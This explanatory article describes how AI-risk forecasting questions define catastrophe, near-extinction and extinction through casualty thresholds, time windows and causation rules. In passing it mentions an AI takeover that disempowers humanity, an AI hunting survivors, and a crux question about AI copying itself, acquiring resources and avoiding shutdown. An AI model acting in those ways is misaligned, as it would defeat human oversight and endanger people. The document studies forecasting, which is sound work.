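# How AI risk forecasts separate global catastrophe from human extinction

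## What does a casualty threshold do in a forecast of AI disaster?

A casualty threshold is the number or share of deaths, or of survivors, at which the event in a forecasting question counts as having happened. People who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) need one because "AI disaster" is too vague to assign a probability to. Two forecasters may both answer "five percent" when one is picturing a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week and the other is picturing the death of everyone on Earth.

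Three thresholds recur in forecasts of AI risk. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least about ten percent of humanity within five years. Near-extinction, a category from the forecasting website Metaculus, is a catastrophe that cuts the human population by at least 95 percent within 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, counted any world population below 5,000 as extinction. All these numbers are conventions, and a forecaster could defend others.

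### The four elements of a question

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the general public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes one question from the panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, giving separate estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The question sets a threshold (more than 10%), a period within which the deaths must fall (five years), a cause (AI) and a deadline, and changing any of these changes the event being forecast.

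A casualty threshold turns a death toll into a yes-or-no outcome. If AI killed 800 million of 8.2 billion people, just under 10%, the answer would be no, the same as after a century in which AI killed nobody. A percentage threshold also needs a base population. LEAP uses the people alive at the start of the five-year period, so births during that period don't offset deaths. The Metaculus questions quoted in the XPT summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute instead concern a reduction in the population, so births do count against deaths.

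The five-year period separates sudden disasters from slow ones. If AI caused 100 million deaths a year for twenty years, two billion people would die, but the answer would still be no because no more than 500 million would die within any five years.

Someone has to decide which deaths count as caused by AI. If a government fires its missiles on the advice of a faulty AI system, the deaths could be attributed to AI, to nuclear war or to both. Question writers can also use the same structure for a different cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a related XPT question that also uses a five-year period but concerns a genetically engineered pathogen and sets the threshold at one percent of humanity.

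The deadline sets the date by which a catastrophe must happen to count. A catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so a forecaster's probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later. The deadline can also fall within the period over which deaths are counted. If the killing starts in 2098 and the death toll passes ten percent in 2101, whether the catastrophe meets a 2100 deadline depends on the exact wording of the forecast question.

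### How to read the answers

Forecasters use the term resolution criteria for the written rules that decide whether a question ends in a yes or a no. Resolving a question means applying those rules once the facts are known. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) is set to close on 1 January 2100 and resolve six months later. Few of today's forecasters will be alive then, and if the answer is yes, there may be nobody left to announce it.

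Studies usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people answer 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 40 percent, the median is 1 percent, while the average is 9.3 percent, mostly because of the 40 percent answer. The median keeps extreme answers from skewing the summary, but it also hides them, so a reader who sees only "1 percent" wouldn't know that someone answered 40.

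Many of these studies compare experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes that record as accuracy over short time horizons, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI or to questions about the distant future.

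A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another is true. LEAP asked for forecasts under two such assumptions: a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent given slow progress and 10 percent given rapid progress. Quoting the 10 percent without its condition would overstate the risk, because an overall forecast weights each answer by the chance of its scenario. For example, a forecaster who gave those two answers and thought the scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall risk at 6 percent.

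### From percentages to people

The thresholds look closer together on paper than they are. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, and leaving births aside, they come to this:

| Threshold | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| Ten percent dead | 820 million | 7.38 billion |
| Population down 95 percent | 7.79 billion | 410 million |
| 5,000 people left | about 99.99994 percent of humanity | 5,000 |

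The 95 percent line and the extinction line are close in deaths, since both mean the loss of nearly everyone, but far apart in survivors. The first leaves 410 million people, more than the United States has today, while the second leaves 5,000, who would fit into a large concert hall. The population would have to halve a little more than four times to fall from 8.2 billion to 410 million, and another sixteen times to reach 5,000.

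"Global catastrophe" covers everything from a disaster that nine in ten people survive to one that nobody survives. A forecast of catastrophe gives the probability that the death toll will fall somewhere in that range, but not where it is likely to fall. Two forecasters can therefore give the same probability even if one expects any AI catastrophe to stop at a billion deaths and the other expects it to kill everyone.

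### Why extinction cannot be likelier than catastrophe

An event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive has also killed more than ten percent of humanity. Every extinction is therefore a catastrophe, while most imaginable catastrophes are not extinctions. Questions that fit inside one another like this are nested, and their probabilities have to obey a simple sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(catastrophe that is not extinction)

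The last term cannot be less than zero, so the probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of catastrophe. A forecaster who gives 2 percent to catastrophe and 3 percent to extinction has made a logical error. The rule also holds for medians, provided the same people answered both questions. If different groups answered them, the median for extinction can exceed the median for catastrophe even if nobody made an error.

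Extinction can be more likely than a catastrophe when the two forecasts have different deadlines or causes. For example, extinction from AI by 2100 can easily be more likely than a catastrophe from AI by 2030, and extinction from AI can be more likely than a catastrophe from an asteroid.

A mismatch in the period in which the deaths must occur is harder to judge. The XPT's catastrophe question requires them to fall within five years, but its extinction question, in the wording Hadshar quotes, has a deadline and no such period. A slow dying-out could then seem to count as extinction without ever having counted as a catastrophe.

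Any extinction by 2100 must include at least one five-year period in which more than a tenth of the people alive at its start die. If no period passed that threshold, at least 90 percent of people would survive each one. After fifteen periods, enough to run from 2026 past the end of 2100, at least 0.9 to the power of 15 would remain, which is about 21 percent, or 1.7 billion people. If a tenth died in every period, the population would take 136 periods, or about 680 years, to fall to 5,000. An extinction by 2100 would therefore also count as a catastrophe, as long as a judge blamed AI for the deaths in both questions.

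Whether deaths cross the threshold depends on which population the percentage is based on. If the rules fixed the threshold at ten percent of today's population, 820 million people could die every five years without the deaths crossing it. At that rate, with no births, no one would be left after fifty years.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Much of the debate about AI concerns another category, existential catastrophe, which means the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why this differs from extinction.

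Greaves begins with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and finds it too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. It is too broad partly because it covers extinction at any time. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry must be about premature extinction. The definition also covers cases where intelligent, sentient successors replace *Homo sapiens*, which need not be a loss. Greaves therefore amends it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

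Counting only extinction is too narrow, because some outcomes that seem about as bad leave people alive. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, the survivors might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to permanently control the whole world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

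The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe cover such cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's includes both premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves argues that "potential", once made precise, means expected value, the average worth of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On the definition Greaves prefers, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of that expected value, where the fraction is measured against what humanity would lose if it went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves deliberately leaves "large" vague and would accept 90 percent or 50 percent.

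In one of Greaves's cases, a global dictatorship takes over and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that someone overthrows it. If the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover and zero after extinction, and life under the regime is also worth zero, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to about 1. That is about 99 percent of the loss extinction would cause, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

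An existential catastrophe is therefore not always a global catastrophe. A permanent takeover that kills no one is existential but crosses no casualty threshold. If a war killed a billion people and the world then recovered, it would cross the ten percent threshold without being existential. A person can consistently consider existential catastrophe either more or less likely than global catastrophe.

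Forecasters use casualty thresholds for a practical reason. A judge can estimate how many people are alive, but as Greaves points out, nobody living through the first years of a dictatorship can be sure that it is permanent, so nobody could resolve a question about whether it is. The Forecasting Research Institute met this problem in a later study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, explains in a reply in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for lost potential. The team settled on extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

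Rosenberg was answering Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had objected that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe Greenblatt expects from an AI takeover. In most of the takeovers Greenblatt has in mind, the economy grows and some humans stay alive, but they no longer control their future. Someone who shares that view might put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI takeover at 40 percent (a made-up figure), but would answer 10 percent under the study's definition. Either number could be quoted as that person's "chance of doom", even though their views are the same in both cases.

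Some surveys combine the two ideas in a single question. In the survey discussed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers for one probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and another who sees a 10 percent chance that it rules over billions of living people could give the same answer, and readers could not tell which outcome each meant.

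## Why ten percent, 95 percent and 5,000 survivors?

All three numbers are recent, and the people who introduced them rarely explained why they chose them. The ten percent threshold comes from the literature on global catastrophic risk, the 95 percent one from a set of Metaculus questions opened in 2018, and the 5,000 one from the XPT. The evidence for testing them comes mainly from the record of past wars, plagues and famines, and from research on how small a population can become and still recover.

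### Where the numbers came from

Early definitions of a global catastrophe set a much lower threshold than the death of ten percent of humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, said that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and the institute didn't say where between them a catastrophe begins.

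ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, attributes the higher figures to a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and contrasts them with the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of ten percent of the world's population. At today's population, that threshold is 82 times the Oxford death toll. COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate, which is more than the Oxford death toll but less than a fiftieth of the ten percent threshold.

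*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) used different thresholds again. In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford guessed the chances that various disasters would kill at least one million people, kill at least one billion people or cause human extinction before 2100. The survey reports their median answers but gives no reason for choosing one million and one billion. A billion people were then about 15 percent of humanity, so the middle threshold was fairly close to the later ten percent.

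The survey had no five-year period, and its wording varied from cause to cause. Participants estimated the total killed in all wars up to 2100, but for pandemics they estimated only the number killed in the single biggest one. Three wars that killed 400 million people each would have crossed the billion line, while three equally deadly pandemics would not. The lowest line, a million deaths, was also of little use for war, since the median participant put the chance of crossing it by 2100 at 98 percent. For superintelligent AI, the median estimates for the three lines, from lowest to highest, were 10, 5 and 5 percent.

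Some researchers describe global catastrophe without a numerical threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes the risk as incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale" or even cause extinction. That wording suits a report to a government, but two forecasters could disagree about whether a given war met it.

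Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, needed criteria that a judge could check. The first question in Besiroglu's Ragnarök series on Metaculus, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), opened on 11 October 2018 and set a five-year period for the fall. Other questions in the series covered particular causes, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu (2022) required a near-extinction to meet the ten percent threshold as well as the 95 percent one. The post gives no reason for either percentage or either period.

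The ten percent condition is redundant, because a population that never lost more than a tenth in five years would still have about 59 percent of its people after 25 years. The 25-year period matters because it leaves time for famine, disease and failed harvests to add to the deaths from the original disaster.

The XPT kept the threshold of ten percent of people dying within five years but replaced the 95 percent threshold with a much stricter one. Hadshar quotes the new wording as the chance that AI will "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, called the two thresholds two types of existential catastrophe. That is a very broad use of the term, since humanity could recover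 from the death of one person in ten.

It is hard to find a published reason for choosing 5,000 rather than 500 or 50,000. The reason was most likely practical. If "extinction" meant that nobody at all survived, one family on a remote island would make the answer no, and a judge would have to search the whole planet to be sure. A small number above zero avoids that. The institute did not always use this threshold. When it surveyed the same forecasters after the tournament, it asked some of them about "human extinction" and, as Hadshar notes, did not define the term further. Others have since used the number, including lbiii, for the AI question on Metaculus in 2024.

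### Ten percent and the historical record

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counted past disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. His program collected Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen killed at least one percent in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the seventeen happened after 1500, or about two a century.

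Events that killed ten percent are too rare to count in this way, so Steinhardt estimated their frequency from a curve. Among the disasters that killed at least one percent, the frequency fell roughly in proportion to the death rate, so that a disaster ten times as deadly was about a tenth as common:

frequency of disasters with death rate *r* ≈ 0.02 per year × (1 percent ÷ *r*)

For the ten percent threshold, the formula gives 0.002 disasters a year, or one every 500 years on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one between now and 2100 would be about 14 percent.

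Very few events in recorded history could have reached the ten percent threshold. The shares below are rough. The range for the 1918 influenza comes from ÓhÉigeartaigh, and the others are based on commonly cited death tolls and estimates of world population. For the older events, those figures are little better than informed guesses.

| Event | Share of humanity killed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 15 to 45 percent | about 7 years |
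| Mongol conquests, 13th and 14th centuries | 5 to 15 percent | over a century |
| Epidemics in the Americas after 1492 | about 10 percent | about a century |
| First World War influenza, 1918–20 | 1 to 5 percent | about 2 years |
| Second World War | about 3 percent | 6 years |
| Great Chinese Famine, 1959–61 | 0.5 to 2 percent | about 3 years |

The Black Death is the only event that probably killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Even on the lower estimates it killed some 75 million people, and about 45 million deaths in its worst five years would have been enough. No war or famine in the table killed close to that share of humanity in five years. The next deadliest events were too slow. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 percent of the Indigenous population of the Americas. But those deaths were spread over a century and averaged about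 half a percent of humanity every five years, so they would not have met a forecasting question's ten percent threshold.

The gap of more than 670 years since the Black Death is consistent with Steinhardt's estimate of one such disaster every five centuries. If they struck at random at that rate, a gap that long would occur about a quarter of the time. A better reason for caution about the estimate is that Steinhardt allowed up to a decade for the deaths, while the forecasting questions allow five years, so the comparable rate should be somewhat lower. Steinhardt also suspects that older disasters are missing from the lists, because the recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. The record has been unusually calm since about 1960, and nobody knows whether that reflects better farming and fewer great wars or a run of luck.

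The curve cannot be extended to the other two thresholds. At a death rate of 100 percent, it would give one extinction every 5,000 years, but *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. Steinhardt looks at the extinction of other species rather than extrapolating from human deaths in this way. Steinhardt's only candidate for a 95 percent loss is the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which some researchers once thought had killed 97 percent of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that more recent evidence makes a near-extinction then unlikely.

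The ten percent threshold is higher than any death toll in living memory, but plague has probably killed that share of humanity at least once, which gives forecasters some history to start from. The threshold also excludes disasters that most people would call catastrophic. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) opens with "one of the gloomiest scenarios" for this century, a great-power war in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons, that kills at least 600 million people. That is ten times the toll of the Second World War by the paper's count, but only about seven percent of humanity. Unless the toll rose well above that minimum, the war would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament that two of the three later helped run.

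There is also no sign that societies break down at ten percent in particular. The closest thing to a proposed breaking point is much higher. Luisa Rodriguez, the host of the Karger interview, had earlier received funding from the Forethought Foundation to study whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience specialists expect the world economy to fail once 40 percent of people have died or stopped working, but Rodriguez could find no written source for the claim.

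### Could 400 million people keep things going?

A 95 percent fall would leave about 410 million people, close to the world's population in the late Middle Ages. People then farmed, built cathedrals and traded across continents without modern industry, so the planet can support that many people living by farming. But survivors of a modern disaster might starve before they could become farmers.

Rodriguez worked through three cases, and the 95 percent line falls between two of them. In the milder one, a disaster kills 90 percent of people, leaving 800 million alive, destroys much infrastructure and darkens the sky as a nuclear winter would. Rodriguez thinks extinction is very unlikely in that case and expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to keep feeding themselves. In the harsher one, 99.99 percent of people die and 800,000 survive, and Rodriguez still considers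 extinction fairly unlikely.

Food already in stores and warehouses would last longer with fewer people to eat it. A stock that could feed today's population for three months could feed 5 percent of it for five years, if it did not rot or burn and people could reach it. Rodriguez calls the time that stored food would last the grace period, and estimates it at between a year and a decade for a disaster that kills half of humanity. Many survivors would also know how to grow food. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, so 50 to 100 million of them would survive a 95 percent loss if the deaths fell evenly. Even if only a tenth of those kept their land, seed and tools, which is Rodriguez's minimum for a much milder disaster, five to ten million people would be farming from the first season and could teach others.

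Capable people can still die if they don't understand local conditions. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, despite having the finest equipment of their day, because they could not hunt as the Inuit around them did. City dwellers who tried to farm after the collapse might do no better. In a nuclear winter, traditional farming would also fail across much of the world, and survivors would have to rely on fishing or cold-tolerant crops until the sky cleared.

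Industry's survival is much more doubtful, because power stations, fertiliser plants and chip factories depend on parts and skills from many countries. Rodriguez found experts who expect a general collapse even if only half of humanity died, including several Princeton academics and Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation. Rodriguez disagrees, arguing that four billion people could surely keep essential systems running in some places. That argument is weaker if only 400 million people survive.

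The 95 percent threshold doesn't account for where the survivors are, which would matter a great deal. If the disaster spared one industrial region and killed nearly everyone elsewhere, 410 million people with an intact power grid might lose little beyond their imports. If it killed 19 in 20 people in every town, a country of 60 million would be left with three million, including one in twenty of its electrical engineers, spread among places that no longer had enough staff to run anything.

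"Near-extinction" is therefore a misleading name for many of the outcomes it covers. Metaculus users gave a 22 percent chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million, according to a forecast listed beside lbiii's question. If humanity did not die out, they gave a 75 percent chance that the population would return to five billion by the year 3000, according to the related questions listed with Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020). The line is useful because it marks a loss far outside recorded history that a census could still confirm.

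### Could 5,000 people survive?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to sustain itself. Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people for humans, provided there are enough of both sexes, so 5,000 is five to fifty times the minimum. A group below the minimum would not necessarily die out, because inbreeding raises the rate of inherited disease without killing everyone. Rodriguez gives the example of the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly despite higher rates of Tay-Sachs disease, cystic fibrosis and several other conditions.

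The example shows that a few hundred people carry enough genetic variety to found a large population, but not that they can survive alone. Those 350 founders lived in towns, among millions of other people who grew grain, forged tools and maintained roads. For the survivors of a global disaster, staying alive without that help would be a harder problem than a lack of genetic variety.

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. A population of 5,000 is below that range. It could have enough genetic diversity to recover, but Rodriguez would expect droughts, failed crops and accidents to wipe it out more often than not.

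A simple model shows how much depends on the way the survivors are grouped. Suppose there are *n* groups, each with a probability *q* of dying out, and that one group's fate has no effect on another's. Humanity dies out only if every group does:

P(extinction) = *q*ⁿ

Rodriguez applies this to eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is about one in 3,000. With only 5,000 people the protection is much weaker:

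| How 5,000 people are grouped | Each group 90% likely to die out | Each group 99% likely to die out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 groups of 1,000 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 groups of 100 | 0.5% | 61% |

Groups of 100 are at the very bottom of the viable range and would probably face worse odds than groups of 1,000, so scattering is less safe than it appears in the lower row. Members of these small groups would also need to find spouses in other groups. Fifty groups spread evenly over the Earth's land, excluding Antarctica, would each have a territory about the size of Argentina. Rodriguez calculated that with 800,000 survivors, groups might have to cross a distance comparable to England or Wales, which people can do on foot. Five thousand people on one fertile island would have much better prospects than 5,000 spread across the continents.

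The model also assumes that whatever killed people has stopped, and Rodriguez deliberately left out second catastrophes. If an AI system kept looking for survivors, the groups' fates would no longer be independent, because the same search could find all of them. The reassuring figures in the table would then not apply.

The threshold of 5,000 survivors is a reasonable but inexact definition of extinction. Humanity would count as extinct if 4,900 healthy people survived together on an island, even though their descendants might repopulate the world, but not if 5,100 starving people survived across fifty valleys. Few plausible disasters would leave a population so close to the threshold, so moving it to 2,000 or 10,000 would probably change few forecasts, though moving it to a million would make a larger difference.

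### A collapse that lasts a million years

The Forecasting Research Institute did use a figure of one million in its 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, but it added a condition about time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, counted an existential catastrophe if humanity went extinct or suffered an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if it begins before 2100 and, without interruption for at least a million years, either

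- the human population stays below one million, or
- the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the second condition means losing around 99 percent of the economy. If people lived on $800 a year each, a little over two dollars a day, 1.25 billion people would produce $1 trillion. A world of up to a billion poor farmers who never rebuilt an industrial economy would therefore meet the definition, although no population threshold in the XPT or on Metaculus would distinguish it from a disaster with a quick recovery.

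The million years stand in for "permanent". The earlier thresholds all count people at one moment or over a few years, so they treat a collapse that ends after a century the same as one that never ends. For anyone who cares about humanity's long-term potential, that difference matters more than almost anything else. Suppose AI leaves 4,000 people alive in 2099 and their descendants repopulate the Earth. That would be an extinction under the XPT's definition, but not an existential catastrophe under the 2023 study's. If AI left 500,000 people alive and their numbers never recovered, it would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. According to Jhrosenberg, some key people on the worried side of the debate agreed to the million-year definition.

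Taken literally, the population condition is very hard to meet while anyone is alive. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by one percent a year would pass a million in about 530 years. At 0.001 percent a year, they would pass it in about 530,000 years, with almost half the time left. For the answer to be yes, something would have to hold the population down for more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. A ruined climate might do this, or an AI that kept a small number of people and allowed no more.

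The definition also covers the case where the survivors eventually die out. If a disaster cut humanity to 50,000 people in 2090 and the last of them died in 2200, humanity would not be extinct by 2100, nor would its population have fallen to the 5,000 threshold by then. But the population would have stayed below one million from 2090 onwards, because zero is below one million. The definition therefore includes slow extinctions that begin before the deadline, which may be its most useful feature.

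A judge could establish some of the possible answers fairly soon. The answer would be no if no collapse had begun by 2100. It would also be no if a collapse had begun but population and economic output later rose back above both thresholds, and people would know this in the year it happened. A yes based on collapse could not be confirmed until about the year 1,002,000, and a single year above both thresholds before then would change the answer to no. Confirming it would also require a million years of continuous economic statistics, which a world that poor or depopulated could not collect.

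Forecasters can still get feedback on such questions, though not from the event. Karger and colleagues had proposed reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split accurate forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams learn their scores within days. The method is attractive here because it works for questions that nobody will ever be able to answer, but the three acknowledge that it measures agreement among forecasters, not objective truth. If all the teams underestimated how quickly a small population can grow, the scores would not reveal it.

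Rosenberg and colleagues instead linked the million-year question to nearer events. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of existential catastrophe as much as possible. One was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants stated how far each answer would move their estimates, so readers in 2030 can see which evidence participants expected to matter, though the collapse will remain a matter of judgement.

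## Which AI disasters would these questions miss or miscount?

Some disasters would count under only some of the XPT, Metaculus and LEAP questions, and others would count under none, even though the questions look similar. The questions differ in what a judge would have to count, over what period, and how large a part AI would have to play.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's catastrophe question counts deaths only if the risk in question led to them. The XPT's extinction rules are more specific about cause. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study that reused the extinction question, says that AI had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. That includes events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. The question that lbiii posted on Metaculus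 uses the same test, according to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The older Ragnarök questions require a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment" of AI systems.

| Question | What a judge counts | Period | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT catastrophe | At least 10% of people dead | 5 years | Must lead to the deaths |
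| XPT extinction | No humans, or fewer than 5,000 | None | Direct or proximate cause, "but for" test |
| Metaculus catastrophe | Population down by at least 10% | 5 years or less | Principal cause |
| Metaculus near-extinction | Population down by at least 95% | 25 years | Principal cause of the catastrophe |
| Metaculus extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people | None | "But for" test |
| LEAP catastrophe | More than 10% of those alive at the start dead | 5 years | "Directly caused by AI" or "AI-related" |

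The last entry has two phrases because the Forecasting Research Institute uses both in its summary of the LEAP results. The second covers far more than the first.

### Slow declines

Suppose that AI makes the world's population shrink by 2 percent a year. The population would fall by 9.6 percent in any five-year period, so it would never meet Metaculus's ten percent test, however long the decline went on. After a century, 87 percent of the population would be gone and about 1.1 billion people would be left. The near-extinction question would also resolve no, because at this rate the population would fall by only 40 percent in 25 years.

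A decline of 2.1 percent a year would just pass the ten percent test, and after a century it would leave 12 percent of the population instead of 13. Only the faster decline would count as a global catastrophe, although the outcomes would be almost the same.

LEAP's rule counts deaths, so it could give a different answer for the 2 percent decline. If 3 percent of people died each year and births replaced a third of them, about 14 percent of those alive at the start of any five-year period would be dead by its end. If the population shrank mainly because people had few children, far fewer would die.

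Falling births can also make a question resolve yes in a case it wasn't meant to cover. If women everywhere had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would eventually shrink by more than 2.1 percent a year. Tamay Besiroglu's question about a ten percent fall from any cause would then resolve yes, even if everyone lived to 90.

A harder case is an AI-designed virus that makes everyone infertile in 2030 and has no other effect. Human extinction would then be certain unless someone found a cure. But in 2100 the youngest people would be about 70, and with enough food and care, more than a billion people could still be alive. Both extinction questions would resolve no. The population would meet the ten percent test some decades after 2030, as people aged, but by then the deaths would be from old age and the virus would be long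 past the "but for" test's one-year limit.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, which are abrupt and large, from accumulative ones, which build up gradually. Vredenburgh, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk, since a few people control the weapons and could start the chain of events on purpose. A five-year period suits that kind of disaster, but suits an accumulative one only if the harm eventually ends in a sudden collapse.

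### Births and ordinary deaths

About 62 million people die in a normal year and about 132 million are born. Over five years, ordinary mortality alone removes just under four percent of the people alive at the start. Whether a rule includes those deaths, and whether it subtracts births, changes how many people a disaster would have to kill. These are rough figures for a starting population of 8.2 billion:

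| What the rule counts | Extra deaths needed if they are sudden | Extra deaths needed if spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the disaster causes | 820 million | 820 million |
| All deaths among people alive at the start | a little over 500 million | a little over 500 million |
| The fall in total population | 820 million | about 1.2 billion |

The XPT's wording belongs in the top row because the risk itself has to lead to the deaths. LEAP's question about AI belongs there too if a judge counts only deaths caused by AI, which would exclude ordinary deaths. But LEAP also asked about a catastrophe "from any cause", which could include old age, and the institute's summary gives no rule that excludes ordinary deaths from that question. Read literally, it would resolve yes if a war killed 600 million people in a week and another 280 million died of the usual causes over the rest of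 the five years. Few forecasters probably read it that way, but if a catastrophe itself killed between 500 and 820 million people, a judge would have to decide whether ordinary deaths also count.

Metaculus's rule requires more deaths from a slow disaster than from a sudden one. Its period is "5 years or less", so if 900 million people died in one month, a judge could compare the population before and after that month, and births would hardly matter. If the same number died evenly over five years while births and other deaths continued as normal, the population would fall by only about 7 percent. The last row of the table assumes normal births, but people would probably have fewer children in a real disaster. If births halved, the deaths needed over five years would drop to about 840 million.

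### When did AI cause it?

A terrorist group might use an AI model to design a virus, then make and release it. Under the "but for" test, AI caused the pandemic if the group could not have done this without the model. But the test covers only the year before "the event", so if the group spent eighteen months in the laboratory after the model had helped, a judge would need to decide whether the event was the release or the whole plot. Under the Ragnarök rule, the judge would have to weigh the model's part against that of the people who chose to kill. The title of the AI question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) also refers to an AI "failure-mode", and a model that did what its user asked has arguably not failed.

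Some question writers on Manifold have made opposite choices about whether to count misuse. One series on disasters before 2029 excludes those caused by an AI following an authorised human's orders. A separate question, on whether AI will cause a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, includes misuse. Traders considered that outcome more likely than a disaster in the first series that killed only 100,000 people. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* attributes the difference to the second question counting misuse and economic damage. If that is right, those two rules affected the forecast more than the tenfold difference in deaths.

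Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and a president who trusts it orders a nuclear strike. Under the "but for" test, a judge must estimate how likely the war would have been without the false warning. In a calm year, war would have been very unlikely, so this one would clearly count as caused by AI. But if a crisis already had a 30 percent chance of ending in war, the war would not have been "extremely unlikely" without AI, and the judge could decide that it doesn't count even though an AI error started it.

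McCaslin and colleagues use a more practical test in their question about whether AI will be involved in nuclear arms by 2030. One way the answer can be yes is if a country has a malfunction or launch and a current or former official of its government blames an AI system for it. A judge can easily check whether an official said this, but the statement is weaker evidence of what happened, because an official who has to explain a disastrous decision has a good reason to blame the software.

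A catastrophe can have only one principal cause, so a judge who blamed the war mainly on nuclear rivalry would have to answer no for AI. But several causes can pass a "but for" test at once, as in this war, which needed both the missiles and the false warning. Forecasts for separate causes under that test can therefore add up to more than the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about this kind of overlap, and their disagreement affects LEAP's estimate of AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks of their own.

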